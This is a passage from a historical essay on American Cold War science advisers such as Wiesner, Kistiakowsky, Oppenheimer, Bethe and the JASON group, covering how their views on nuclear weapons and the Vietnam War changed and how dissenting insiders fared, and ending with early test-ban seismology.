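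In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986*, Wiesner said that the panel had at least started out believing the CIA's figures. The administration did too, and told Congress to expect a gap. Two Democratic senators, Stuart Symington and Henry Jackson, passed the warning to Kennedy's presidential campaign, which made it a central theme.

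The missile gap did not exist. American U-2 spy planes were photographing the Soviet Union and finding almost no missiles outside the test sites. York had nearly complete access to this intelligence at the Pentagon. He told the National Security Archive that the Soviet missiles were so big they had to travel by rail, so analysts looked along the railways and near the likely factories, and found missiles at only two places. But the flights had covered about a tenth of one per cent of the country. York and Eisenhower concluded that there was very probably no gap, but neither could prove it. Others with the same photographs, especially in the Air Force, concluded that the Soviets were hiding their missiles well.

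Wiesner learned of the new evidence against a missile gap in the summer of 1960, while advising Kennedy's campaign. He asked Kistiakowsky, by then Eisenhower's science adviser, to get the president to brief Kennedy's team, but the White House was reluctant. Wiesner tried to persuade the campaign to drop the missile gap as a theme, but secrecy laws kept him from explaining why, and he failed. He had changed his mind by then, but his public silence helped a claim he knew was wrong survive until the election. Soon after the inauguration, he and Carl Kaysen, another White House adviser, told Kennedy that there was substantial evidence against a gap. By the end of 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had four operational intercontinental missiles. *A perilous sense of security*, an article on MIT's web pages about Wiesner, describes the American missile force as dominant for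 many years after 1957.

The correction affected people differently. Daniel Ellsberg had joined RAND in the late 1950s believing that he was working to prevent a Soviet first strike, and he later wrote that the corrected count of four had destroyed the premise of his work. Wiesner used the new facts to argue for a smaller force, within Eisenhower's limit of 200 missiles. He reasoned that the Soviets would match whatever the Americans built, so the Americans should decide how many missiles they wanted the Soviets to have. Nobody took this seriously, and he and Kaysen raised their proposal to 400. Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, chose 1,000. By Wiesner's account, McNamara said that after all the talk of a gap he could not ask Congress for fewer without getting "murdered".

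Better intelligence removed Wiesner's reason for alarm, but in another part of the interview held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, he traced his conviction that a small force was enough to years of work on missiles, aircraft and air defence. That work persuaded him that nuclear weapons had no use except to stop others from using theirs. He liked to say that a hundred bombs on a hundred cities would be more than enough to deter anyone. He had also worked hard on missile defence but gave it up for engineering reasons. The defender had to protect every place in the country while the attacker could choose a few, cheap decoys could confuse the system, and the engineers building the parts were discouraged. The Gaither study had already put him off large shelter programmes, which he thought would alter American life and frighten both the Europeans and the Russians.

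### Kistiakowsky and the barrier

A month before he died, Kistiakowsky said that working in the White House had turned him against his earlier views on nuclear weapons. He told an interviewer in The Harvard Crimson's *Military Hardware Should Not Be Our Policy* (1982) that political thinking had been "completely absent" from his mind at Los Alamos because he wanted to win the war. Later, while working for Eisenhower, he watched Cabinet members make important decisions about subjects they did not understand, and he came to share the president's fear of the military's demands for money and weapons.

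His break with the Pentagon came over Vietnam. He and Wiesner had campaigned for Lyndon Johnson in 1964, believing that he was the peace candidate. They told the journalist Elinor Langer in a joint 1971 interview, reported in *Presidential Advisors*, that they wrote Johnson several letters in the winter of 1965 to 1966 about ways to end the war and got a "pointed brush-off". They had formed a small discussion group in Boston to look for a way out of the war. The group wanted to examine a plan for pulling American troops back into defended enclaves but didn't know where the troops and civilians were, so it asked the Pentagon for a briefing. The Pentagon sent an official with the data and later offered to pay for a summer study, and the group ended up working for the department.

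The 1966 study brought together 47 scientists under JASON. Bridger (2011) uses their letters and memos to reconstruct what followed in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*. The scientists proposed a barrier across North Vietnam's routes for sending soldiers and supplies south. Hidden sensors would detect movement and call in air strikes, and aircraft would scatter small mines, each able to blow off a foot, at 50,000 per square kilometre in the most heavily mined strip. Kistiakowsky recommended further study, but McNamara preferred to take the risk of going ahead immediately and wanted him to advise the general in charge.

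Kistiakowsky hesitated to take the job because he opposed the administration's policy and thought he would no longer be free to say so. He telephoned McNamara and asked whether the barrier could be used to make the bombing of North Vietnam unnecessary. McNamara assured him that he would try to use it that way if it worked. Kistiakowsky then accepted the job on that basis and recruited other scientists from the study.

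The generals did not share Kistiakowsky's aim. William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, correctly suspected that some people hoped to use the barrier to stop the bombing. In a July 1967 memo, Kistiakowsky wrote that the war had to be scaled down at once, even if somebody had to "assert convincingly" that the barrier would work without knowing whether it would. Robert Ginsburgh, on the National Security Council staff, complained that JASON had judged the bombing much more harshly than the barrier.

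McNamara now told Kistiakowsky that policy could not change until the barrier had proved itself militarily, and the bombing continued. In November 1967 George Pimentel, a Berkeley chemist, invited Kistiakowsky to join an antiwar effort. Kistiakowsky declined because he did not want to jeopardise a classified project. This is close to James Thomson's effectiveness trap. But Kistiakowsky added that the project would probably fail, and that he would then have no alternative but to "go into opposition".

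In December 1967, Kistiakowsky wrote to McNamara, who was on his way out of office, that it was "intellectually unacceptable" to continue with a project that would tend to expand the war under existing policy. He announced his resignation to the other scientists on 13 January 1968, but kept his part-time posts with PSAC and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Some colleagues wanted to resign together, but he insisted that each decide alone, as a matter of conscience. Most stayed. Fredrik Zachariasen, a Caltech physicist who had wanted a joint resignation, later explained that few were ready to quit immediately, and that Johnson's announcement in March that he would not run again gave them hope of a change in policy.

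Kistiakowsky sent about a hundred acquaintances a careful letter about the war that hinted at his resignation. He received roughly seventy letters of support and one angry denunciation. Many of the supporters explained why they were not resigning themselves. David Caldwell, who served on the same committee, thought he would have just as little effect outside. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist, asked himself whether he could be more helpful inside or outside and concluded that neither looked promising.

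When the story reached *Science* magazine in March, over his objections, Kistiakowsky assured a colleague that resigning did not mean he had "grown long hair" and become a "peacenik". Even after leaving, he kept his letter unpublished because, he explained, he hoped to work for a presidential candidate, most likely Nelson Rockefeller, and did not want to reduce his usefulness. For *When Will Intellectuals Become Activists?*, printed in The Harvard Crimson that May, he would say only that he loved his country and tried to live by certain moral standards.

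Working on the barrier changed his opinion of what he could achieve from inside the Pentagon, but not his opinion of the war, which he had opposed before he took the job. From 1968 he gave his spare time to arms control, and in 1977 he became chairman of the Council for a Livable World, which campaigned for it.

### Bethe and Teller

York's 2005 lecture compares eight leading physicists of the same generation, including Bethe and Teller. They had lived through the same wars and depression, almost all had worked on the atomic bomb, and they knew one another well. Yet four thought the hydrogen bomb was a good idea and four thought it was terrible. Those who had fled Europe also disagreed, with Bethe and Enrico Fermi opposing the bomb and Teller and John von Neumann supporting it.

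Bethe agreed with Oppenheimer's committee when it advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949. York says Bethe argued that the bomb would take people and materials away from more useful nuclear work. Yet Bethe went to Los Alamos after Truman decided to go ahead. York says he worked there on a very large fission bomb, which he offered as a better way to get a big explosion. Bethe also worked on the hydrogen bomb, once the Korean War had begun and Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had found a design that looked workable.

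Bethe's work on the hydrogen bomb is weak evidence that he had come to approve of it. Fermi signed a statement in 1949 calling it an evil thing "in any light", but he also went to Los Alamos to work on it. York explains that Fermi, who had come from Fascist Italy, thought the political system in a democracy should decide such questions, even when he disagreed. Bethe may have reasoned similarly, or the Korean War may have frightened him. Teller had defended the work by saying he was afraid of ignorance. In a 1996 interview that Bridger quotes, Bethe replied that he would have been happy "if we had remained ignorant", which suggests that his view of the weapon had not changed. After Sputnik, Eisenhower brought Bethe in as an adviser, and Bethe became a leading scientific supporter of a ban on nuclear tests.

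Teller had wanted a hydrogen bomb since 1942, and he continued to want new weapons and the tests to develop them, though his reasons varied. In June 1957 he, Lawrence and a third physicist told Eisenhower that a test ban would prevent them from developing "clean" bombs, which would cause less fallout. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* records that he and Lawrence told the press afterwards about weapons that were 96 per cent "pure". Teller later published a list of ways in which the Soviets could cheat on a ban. In 1963, when senators asked him why the Soviets would sign even a partial ban, he suggested that they might already have solved missile defence. York regarded this as Teller's standard method, admitting that he did not know the Soviets' motive and then describing an alarming one. But Teller would also have found a new objection to each agreement if he sincerely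 believed that the Soviets would exploit any of them.

| Adviser | Earlier position | Post | Later position | Direction of change | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| York | Expected breakthroughs in weapons | Livermore, PSAC, Pentagon research chief | Publicly opposed missile defence by about 1970; later doubted that a total test ban would last | Hardened, then partly softened | Eisenhower turned to arms control at the same time |
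| Kistiakowsky | Gave no thought to arms control during the war; opposed the Vietnam War by 1965 | White House science adviser, barrier adviser | Campaigned for nuclear arms control; still opposed the war | Hardened on nuclear weapons; unchanged on Vietnam | Anger over Vietnam may have coloured his memory of the White House |
| Wiesner | Believed the 1957 missile estimates; worked on missile defence | Gaither panel, PSAC, White House science adviser | Favoured a few hundred secure missiles and no missile defence | Hardened | An engineer might have reached the same conclusions at MIT |
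| Bethe | Opposed the hydrogen bomb | Los Alamos, adviser to Eisenhower | Argued for a test ban | Softened in what he worked on, then hardened | The Korean War; his belief may never have changed |
| Teller | Wanted the hydrogen bomb from 1942 | Los Alamos, Livermore | Opposed test bans in 1957 and 1963 | None | His certainty came before any government post of the Cold War |

### When and where the changes came

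York, Kistiakowsky and Wiesner all said their beliefs changed while they were serving. York and Kistiakowsky made their strongest public statements after they left, York about eight years after leaving the Pentagon. Leaving seems to have freed them to say publicly what they already thought. Wiesner argued for fewer missiles while in office, but he did so privately, to the president.

Working in the weapons laboratories made advisers more supportive of weapons, at least at first. Victor Weisskopf, a physicist at wartime Los Alamos, had secretly wished that the bomb would prove impossible. In a memoir that Bridger quotes, he wrote that his misgivings and those of his colleagues faded "imperceptibly" as they became absorbed in the daily work. York had faith in breakthroughs while he was at Livermore, but it weakened after he moved to Washington, probably partly because his job had changed. A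 laboratory director promotes his own staff's inventions, whereas the head of Pentagon research, as York became, has to choose among everyone's. York also heard many claims that the country was doomed without some new device.

The views of scientists on the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) seem to have depended a good deal on which president they served, so working for the White House did not simply make them independent. York turned towards arms control when Eisenhower did, and he may have been socialised into that view even though it was dovish. Selection also played a part. In York's telling, Eisenhower's new advisers after Sputnik included Bethe but none of the "nuclear fire eaters" who had advised the president before. Under Johnson, the committee drew scientists the other way. Bridger reports that by the end of 1966 almost a quarter of PSAC's discussions dealt directly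 with Vietnam, and that its chairman, Donald Hornig, spent much of his time defending the war to other scientists.

Selection later changed the laboratories as well. *Wolfe on Bridger, 'Scientists at War'* (Wolfe 2015), a review of the book based on Bridger's dissertation, describes how the workforce of defence laboratories became younger, more conservative and more compliant in the 1970s. By then, most of their researchers had settled the moral question before they applied.

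### How far to trust the later accounts

York, Kistiakowsky and Wiesner told most of these stories long afterwards, when restraint had become part of their reputations. Someone who helped to build the arsenal has an obvious reason to remember having doubts early. According to an abstract of York's memoir, *Making weapons, talking peace*, his explanation of his own change "leaves the reader with a puzzle". Magraw reports that York thought colleagues who never changed supported the arms race because of "psychic and spiritual needs", since they drew much of their self-esteem from what they considered a holy cause. A critic could use the same theory to explain why a retired weapons designer takes up arms control.

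Some of these memories are wrong on details. In 1982 Kistiakowsky said that the Secretary of State had asked him to work on Vietnam, but letters and memos from the time show that it was McNamara, the Secretary of Defense. York credited Bethe with designing the large fission bomb that the United States exploded in 1952, but most histories credit a younger physicist, Theodore Taylor. Neither error is serious, but the year in which somebody changed his mind is the same kind of detail and could also be misremembered. The diary that Kistiakowsky (1976) kept as Eisenhower's adviser is a better guide to his views in those years than the interview, because he wrote it before Vietnam disillusioned him.

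Papers from the time can mislead too. York regularly testified to Congress about a programme of research satellites that was really a cover for spy satellites, so his public statements from those years are poor evidence of what he knew or thought. In 1967 four JASON scientists wrote a secret report against using nuclear weapons in Vietnam and deliberately left out moral arguments. One of them, Steven Weinberg, later admitted that he had expected its conclusions from the start and, for ethical reasons, would not have helped write it otherwise.

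The best evidence for any of the five is Kistiakowsky's correspondence of 1967 and 1968. Two months before he went into opposition, he told Pimentel that he expected to do so, when he could not have known how events would turn out. McNamara's assurance rests on Kistiakowsky's own account, written a few months after he resigned. But in September 1967 McNamara warned Johnson that expectations of impressive early results from the barrier might create a "clamor" to substitute it for other military measures, which suggests that McNamara knew what Kistiakowsky wanted. Wolfe objects that because Bridger relies on the scientists' own words, she is mostly confined to the issues that troubled them. If an adviser changed his mind without noticing, such letters would show little sign of it.

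These five prominent men are not a representative sample. They are famous partly because they advised presidents or fought in public, and people who break with an institution write more about it than people who quietly come to agree with it. There is also no matched group of outsiders to compare them with. York and Wiesner had not been campaigning for restraint before they started, so their careers cannot show whether service weakens demands for restraint. Only Bethe at Los Alamos and Kistiakowsky on the barrier took up the work while already opposed to the policy behind it. Both did the work and, as far as anyone can tell, kept their objections.

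## What happened to insiders who opposed official policy?

Between 1949 and 1973, American science advisers who disagreed with the government over the hydrogen bomb, the Vietnam War and the Nixon White House's projects objected in secret, objected in public, or left. They usually failed to change the policy. Whether they kept their posts seems to have depended less on their original advice than on what they did after the president had decided.

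### The committee's advice against the hydrogen bomb

In September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Within weeks Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and the Berkeley physicist Luis Alvarez were urging Washington to respond with a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. It would use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more would make the explosion larger, with no obvious limit. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee (GAC), chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to make an all-out effort to build it.

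*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) uses letters and minutes to show that several members of the General Advisory Committee (GAC) had already changed their minds about the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. In September 1945 Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton advised against developing it. Compton summarised their view as "we should prefer defeat in war" to a victory won through the disaster its use would cause. By early 1947 Fermi was promoting work on the Super and Oppenheimer was reluctantly supporting it. The recent failure of talks on international control of atomic energy is a likelier explanation for this shift than their having just joined the GAC, because Compton, who was not on the committee, moved the same way soon afterwards.

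Oppenheimer changed his position again within days. On 21 October 1949 he wrote to James Conant, the president of Harvard and a fellow member, that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". Conant had already told him that the Super would be built "over my dead body". David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, wrote in his diary that in the committee's closed discussion on 29 October, Conant was flatly against the bomb on moral grounds, Fermi thought the country had to explore it, and the physicist Isidor Rabi expected the government to go ahead. By the next day all eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build it. Oppenheimer later attributed his own change to Conant's influence.

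The General Advisory Committee (1949) opposed developing the hydrogen bomb, even though it thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. Its members objected that using the weapon would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had. But they supported expanding the rest of the arsenal, and in the same report they asked the commission to study ways of making more fissionable material and to work harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

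Lee DuBridge, a member of the committee and president of Caltech, worked out the Super's military value that December. The area a bomb destroys grows as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys only 100 times the area. He thought thirty atomic bombs would probably do as well as one Super against any realistic target. Each Super would use the fissionable material and reactor time needed to make eight atomic bombs. After allowing for the extra work, he estimated that the Super would destroy only two to three times as much area for the same resources.

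The members of the General Advisory Committee disagreed about how firmly the United States should renounce the hydrogen bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge, wrote in the majority annex that it "should never be produced". They argued that even if the Soviets built one, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its atomic bombs, and that it could set an example by holding back.

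In their minority annex, Fermi and Rabi used harsher moral language than the majority but asked for a weaker commitment. They wanted Truman to say that developing the weapon was wrong "on fundamental ethical principles" and to invite other countries to pledge not to build it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because a country would have to test the bomb to develop it and others would very probably detect the test. If the Soviets refused, the United States could reconsider. Galison and Bernstein point out that Fermi and Rabi never explained why a Soviet Super would make an American one necessary, since they also thought atomic bombs were enough for retaliation. None of the eight explained why the committee had supported slower work on the Super since 1947.

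### How Truman decided

The commissioners split three to two against the bomb. Lilienthal (1949), in *Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman*, attached the GAC's advice to the commissioners' memorandum and accurately reported its six-to-two division, so the advice reached the president intact. Gordon Dean, one of the two dissenting commissioners, objected that renouncing the weapon would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. In January 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that in war it was "folly to argue whether one weapon is more immoral than another".

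Truman relied heavily on Dean Acheson, his Secretary of State. Acheson heard Oppenheimer's case in private and, as an associate recalled, asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. Oppenheimer concluded that he had lost and gave up his plan to appeal to Truman directly.

He could not appeal to the public either, because Truman barred government employees and scientific advisers from discussing the Super publicly after *The Washington Post* reported on it in November. Scientists without advisory posts could still speak out, and the chemist Harold Urey publicly urged the country to build it. On 31 January three officials, including a reluctant Lilienthal, recommended going ahead, and Truman agreed in a seven-minute meeting. In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman said he had directed the commission to "continue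 its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb.

Galison and Bernstein consider the decision virtually inevitable, given Truman's inclinations and the pressure from Congress. An open debate might still have made the decision harder. In a poll that March, 68 per cent of Americans wanted to seek international control before proceeding, and 23 per cent did not.

Lilienthal told the GAC the news that afternoon and wrote that the meeting was "like a funeral party". When some members asked whether they should resign, he urged them not to. They stayed, but soon found that officials expected more from them than silence. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, complained that the members had a responsibility "not to be neutral or apathetic" about the commission's programmes, whatever they felt personally. He wanted Oppenheimer to help recruit young theorists and hoped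 that Conant would encourage a Harvard physicist to come.

### Oppenheimer's alternatives to city bombing

Oppenheimer stayed on as chairman and argued for other ways to defend the country. Late in 1950 he chaired a panel that wanted Los Alamos to focus on smaller and more efficient atomic bombs and to treat the Super as a distant prospect. He then helped write the report of Project Vista, a secret study run from Caltech. In early 1952 the report urged the military to prepare to fight with tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for use against armies) and to rely less on long-range bombing. That summer he took part in an MIT study that called for a chain of radar stations to warn of Soviet bombers.

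He wanted to move nuclear war away from cities and to protect Americans without threatening Soviet civilians. Supporters of disarmament would have seen little restraint in this, since it required more nuclear weapons and gave generals more occasions to use them. But the GAC had recommended tactical weapons in the same October 1949 report that opposed the Super, so his support for them was not a retreat from his position then.

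Oppenheimer retreated from his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. In early 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out how to use radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the hydrogen bomb's fuel, which removed many technical obstacles. Teller reported that Oppenheimer warmly supported the new design that June. Oppenheimer later explained that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, then argue afterwards about what to do with it.

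In the spring of 1952, Oppenheimer tried once more to stop the hydrogen bomb. Acheson had asked a panel of consultants to study long-term possibilities for arms control with the Soviets. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list Oppenheimer alongside Allen Dulles of the CIA and Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war. To Acheson's surprise, the panel proposed postponing the first full hydrogen bomb test, planned for that autumn, and seeking an agreement with the Soviets that neither side would test one. Like Fermi and Rabi, the members reasoned that a country could not develop the weapon without testing it.

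Nobody influential in Washington supported them. Truman wanted to postpone the test for a few days, until after the presidential election, but even he failed because the commission's advisers thought the delay would be too wasteful. The United States exploded the device on 1 November 1952.

McGeorge Bundy, the panel's secretary, later wrote in The New York Review of Books that the two governments may have missed "a great opportunity for workable arms control". York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, judged that the GAC had been basically correct. The first American hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry came in March 1954, twenty months before the first true Soviet one. This gap supports York's judgment because it suggests that the United States could safely have waited, but it does not show that the Soviets would have agreed to stop. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet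 bomb, later thought that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or stupidity.

By the time of the test, Oppenheimer had lost his main post. In the spring of 1952, Urey and three other chemists wrote to Truman to oppose Oppenheimer's reappointment, and the FBI was collecting similar complaints from Teller and others. The Air Force also distrusted Oppenheimer, because Vista threatened its case for big bombers. Truman let the terms of Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge run out that summer. Conant wrote in his diary that he was leaving "a bad business now threatening to become really bad". But Rabi, who had called the Super evil in 1949, became the committee's next chairman.

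### What the hearing taught

In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet spy, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. Lewis Strauss, one of the two commissioners who had favoured the bomb in 1949, was now chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance, and he asked for a hearing. A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. The charges included his past Communist associations and his conduct over the bomb.

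The commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, cross-examined Oppenheimer about the General Advisory Committee's 1949 advice. In extracts in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer said that the committee had never meant its opposition to be unqualified and permanent. Robb then read out the annex's statement that a super bomb should never be produced, and Oppenheimer conceded that he had signed it. Oppenheimer also testified that he had not known what Glenn Seaborg, who had missed the committee's meeting, thought of the weapon. Robb produced a letter in which Seaborg had given Oppenheimer his view two weeks before the meeting, and Oppenheimer admitted that his testimony was untrue. A hostile witness quoted by Time said that opposing the bomb had shown "exceedingly poor judgment".

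*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reprints Vannevar Bush's protest that Oppenheimer was "being pilloried because he had strong opinions". The board still voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. The majority found him loyal but was troubled by his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy commissioners upheld the result four to one in late June, just before his consulting contract expired. They said they were judging his character and associations and had not held his opinions on the bomb against him.

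Few scientists who had read the transcript could find that reassuring. Oppenheimer had given his advice in secret, at the government's request, and a government lawyer had used it to attack him more than four years later. Technical objections also drew suspicion. Strauss had complained in 1951 that people who once opposed the Super for moral reasons were now finding scientific objections to it. An adviser who lost the argument and stayed could not be sure that obeying the decision was enough, because Borden had wondered whether opponents of the bomb could put forth "their best effort", a suspicion that was hard to disprove.

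Other opponents of the bomb fared much better. In February 1950 Hans Bethe wrote to Bradbury that developing the weapon was "morally wrong", and he later advised Eisenhower. Conant became the American High Commissioner in Germany. Oppenheimer was more vulnerable because of his left-wing past, his lies to wartime security officers about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence, and his personal quarrel with Strauss. His accusers also concentrated on what he did after Truman's decision, claiming above all that he had discouraged other scientists from working on the bomb. Scientists could reasonably conclude that they were free to oppose a weapon before the president decided, but that organising others against it afterwards was dangerous.

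Galison and Bernstein found that all eight witnesses against Oppenheimer at his 1954 security hearing had supported the hydrogen bomb in 1949, but so had five of those who testified for him, including Bradbury. Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in other hands. He kept his influence in Washington, but many physicists shunned him, so advisers after 1954 had reason to fear their colleagues' anger as well as the government's.

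### JASON's advice on Vietnam

The JASON scientists who studied the Vietnam War in the summer of 1966 stuck to technical questions, but their answers undermined official policy. The United States had been bombing North Vietnam since early 1965, partly to stop it from sending soldiers and supplies south. The scientists concluded that the bombing had "no measurable direct effect" on North Vietnam's ability to support the war in the South. The country had few factories worth bombing, and most of its weapons came from the Soviet Union and China. Its forces in the South needed so few supplies that even damaged roads could carry them. The scientists saw no firm basis for thinking that heavier bombing would work.

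The JASON scientists offered the electronic barrier as an alternative to the bombing. McNamara took their advice seriously, and in October he recommended that President Johnson build the barrier and stop increasing the bombing of the North. Johnson let the barrier go ahead, but American aircraft dropped about 226,000 tons of bombs on North Vietnam in 1967, up from about 136,000 the year before. A second JASON study reached the same conclusion about the bombing in December 1967, again with little effect on Johnson. Wolfe quotes Johnson's answer to such advice, from a memo to his national security adviser: "I basically do not regard bombing as a matter of science".

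The scientists had proposed the barrier as a substitute for bombing North Vietnam, but the military used it for its own purposes. It began building a line of strongpoints south of the border between North and South Vietnam but never finished it. Aircraft scattered the sensors along the supply trails in Laos, and in early 1968 American marines used some of them to aim artillery and air strikes around their besieged base at Khe Sanh. After Johnson stopped the bombing of the North that November, the Air Force sent many more aircraft over Laos, where the sensors helped them find trucks to bomb. Kistiakowsky had resigned by then.

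Four JASON members also wrote the secret 1967 report against using tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam. One of them, Freeman Dyson, recalled that a senior military man had alarmed them by remarking that it might be useful to drop a nuclear weapon occasionally to keep the enemy guessing. They estimated that replacing the conventional bombing campaign would take about 3,000 nuclear weapons a year. The enemy's soldiers were scattered in forests and hard to hit, while American troops were crowded into a few large bases and ports. The Americans would therefore have more to lose if the Soviets or the Chinese supplied the enemy with similar weapons.

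The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, but the report may have had no influence on that decision. When General Westmoreland's staff began planning for their possible use in early 1968, President Johnson ordered the work to stop. Nobody has shown that he had read or heard of the report, and he had many other reasons to stop the planning, including the risk of war with China.

JASON's work on the war became widely known in 1971, when newspapers published the Pentagon Papers. In April 1972 protesters occupied Columbia University's physics building, where several JASON members had offices, and demanded that they leave the group. That summer the physicist Murray Gell-Mann had to abandon a lecture in Paris when the audience insisted that he first answer for his work with JASON. Protesters disrupted lectures by another member, Sidney Drell, in Italy and Corsica. A group of scientists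 in Berkeley published a pamphlet, *Science Against the People*, which named members and described their work.

The protesters knew from the Pentagon Papers that JASON had criticised the bombing, but they thought this did not excuse designing a system that scattered mines and guided air strikes. Members who defended themselves argued that the war would have gone on without them, and that somebody had to tell officials the bombing was failing. But officials had already heard that in 1966 and 1967, and the bombing had continued. The members had not softened their advice, but they had given it only in secret, so it could not influence the public until Ellsberg leaked it.

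### The end of the President's Science Advisory Committee

Nixon chose DuBridge as his science adviser when he took office in 1969, even though DuBridge had signed the 1949 annex against the hydrogen bomb. Quiet advice could still succeed. According to Hymans's (2016) review of Bridger's *Scientists at War*, Bridger credits DuBridge and other scientists with persuading the administration to support ratifying the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and to cut back the spraying of defoliants in Southeast Asia.

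Some current and former advisers caused trouble by opposing official policy in public. In 1969 several former presidential advisers testified in Congress against Nixon's missile defence system. Richard Garwin, a physicist and then a member of PSAC, had chaired a White House panel that recommended ending government support for industry's development of a supersonic airliner. The White House kept the panel's report secret. When Congress held hearings in 1970, Garwin testified against the aircraft, relying on information that was already public. Congress cut off the money in March 1971, and the White House released the report that August, after a lawsuit.

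Garwin's critics thought he had broken an understanding that the whole committee depended on, because a president will not ask an adviser for a frank opinion if the adviser may later repeat it to Congress. Garwin replied, in effect, that he served the president as an adviser but had not given up his rights as a citizen. The White House was also asking Congress for money while withholding a report it had commissioned, which went against the request. If Garwin had kept quiet, members of Congress might have assumed that the president's scientists approved.

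After winning re-election in November 1972, Nixon asked his appointees for their resignations, and he accepted those of the PSAC members. In January 1973 he announced that he was abolishing the White House science office and giving its duties to the head of the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency that funds research. The committee got no hearing like the one the government held in 1954 before it removed a single adviser.

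The quarrels over missile defence and the airliner had convinced people around Nixon that the scientists were disloyal, but there may have been other reasons for abolishing the committee. Nixon was also cutting the number of offices that reported to him, Henry Kissinger's staff had already taken over much of the advice on weapons, and the committee had been losing influence since Johnson's presidency. Garwin kept working with JASON and advising the government for decades, so officials evidently still wanted his expertise in physics.

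### Who remained

Hymans describes how dissent and exclusion reinforced each other. While leading scientists broadly supported the Cold War, presidents let them adjust how it was conducted. As they began to reject the policy itself, officials listened to them less, which made the scientists more hostile. From the late 1960s, many of them left government service. The government could find other scientists, so it did not have to persuade its critics.

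Bridger thinks the Pentagon found willing researchers partly at less famous universities and at new defence companies. In 1967 the Pentagon paid for more than a third of the research on MIT's main campus and 98 per cent of the work at its Lincoln Laboratory. Protests then made such contracts harder to defend at elite universities. Wolfe recounts that universities with fewer scruples, such as Northeastern University in Boston, took on more of the work and became major centres of defence research in the 1970s and 1980s.

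Selection also explains why so few researchers in the defence laboratories of the mid-1970s agonised over their work. Bridger found that managers cutting costs had pushed out older employees, while young scientists who disliked military work applied elsewhere. Most of those who remained had therefore made their ethical choices before the laboratories hired them.

Hymans doubts part of this account because Bridger studied the papers of elite scientists and looked less closely at researchers at less famous institutions. He suspects that many of those researchers worried about their responsibilities as much as anyone at MIT did. But even among scientists willing to refuse military money, few objected to weapons work as such. About six thousand researchers pledged in the 1980s not to work on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Only 15 per cent of them cited a moral objection to weapons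 research, while two in five objected mainly that the system was a bad technical idea.

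## What did insiders win on nuclear testing, and at what price?

Nuclear testing was the issue on which the science advisers came closest to success. Hans Bethe and his allies on PSAC, the White House science committee, wanted to ban all nuclear explosions, partly because neither superpower would readily trust a new type of warhead it had never tested. In 1963 they got a treaty that banned tests in the air, under water and in space but allowed them underground. In 1995 a JASON study supported a complete ban, and the weapons laboratories received a costly research programme alongside it.

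Testing became a public issue in 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and one of the crew died. Disarmament talks had been stuck for years because the Americans wanted a system of control before any agreement and the Soviets wanted to ban the bomb first. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, diplomats on both sides suggested a test ban in 1957 as a small, manageable first step. President Eisenhower then insisted that scientists work out how to catch cheating before the diplomats negotiated. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, objected that technical experts could not solve a political problem, but in May 1958 he agreed to let them meet.

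### How a seismic station tells a bomb from an earthquake

Scientists can detect an explosion in the open air from its sound waves, radio pulse and drifting radioactive dust. A bomb buried deeply enough produces only a tremor. The fastest part of the tremor, the P-wave, travels through the earth's interior much as sound travels through air. Scientists can locate its source by comparing when it reaches several stations, but it is harder to tell whether the source was a bomb or an earthquake.

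In 1958 the experts relied mainly on the direction in which the ground first moved to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the ground at every station should move up first. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing the surrounding rock in some directions and pulling it in others, so the ground at some stations moves down first. One clear downward first movement therefore rules out a bomb, but upward movement at every station doesn't prove there was one, because all the stations may lie where an earthquake pushed the rock.

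The method fails when the signal is weak. The ground is always trembling slightly from storms and traffic, and a small P-wave emerges from this noise so gradually that nobody can say which way it began. Air Force specialists, in an appendix to Lay (1958), *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, doubted that first motion would be much use at long range for explosions below 5 kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.)

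Using more seismometers makes the signal clearer. The signal reaches neighbouring instruments almost together, so their readings add up, while the noise at each one is different and partly cancels out. Clarity grows with the square root of the number of instruments, so going from 10 to 100 makes the signal about three times clearer.

### What the 1958 panels concluded

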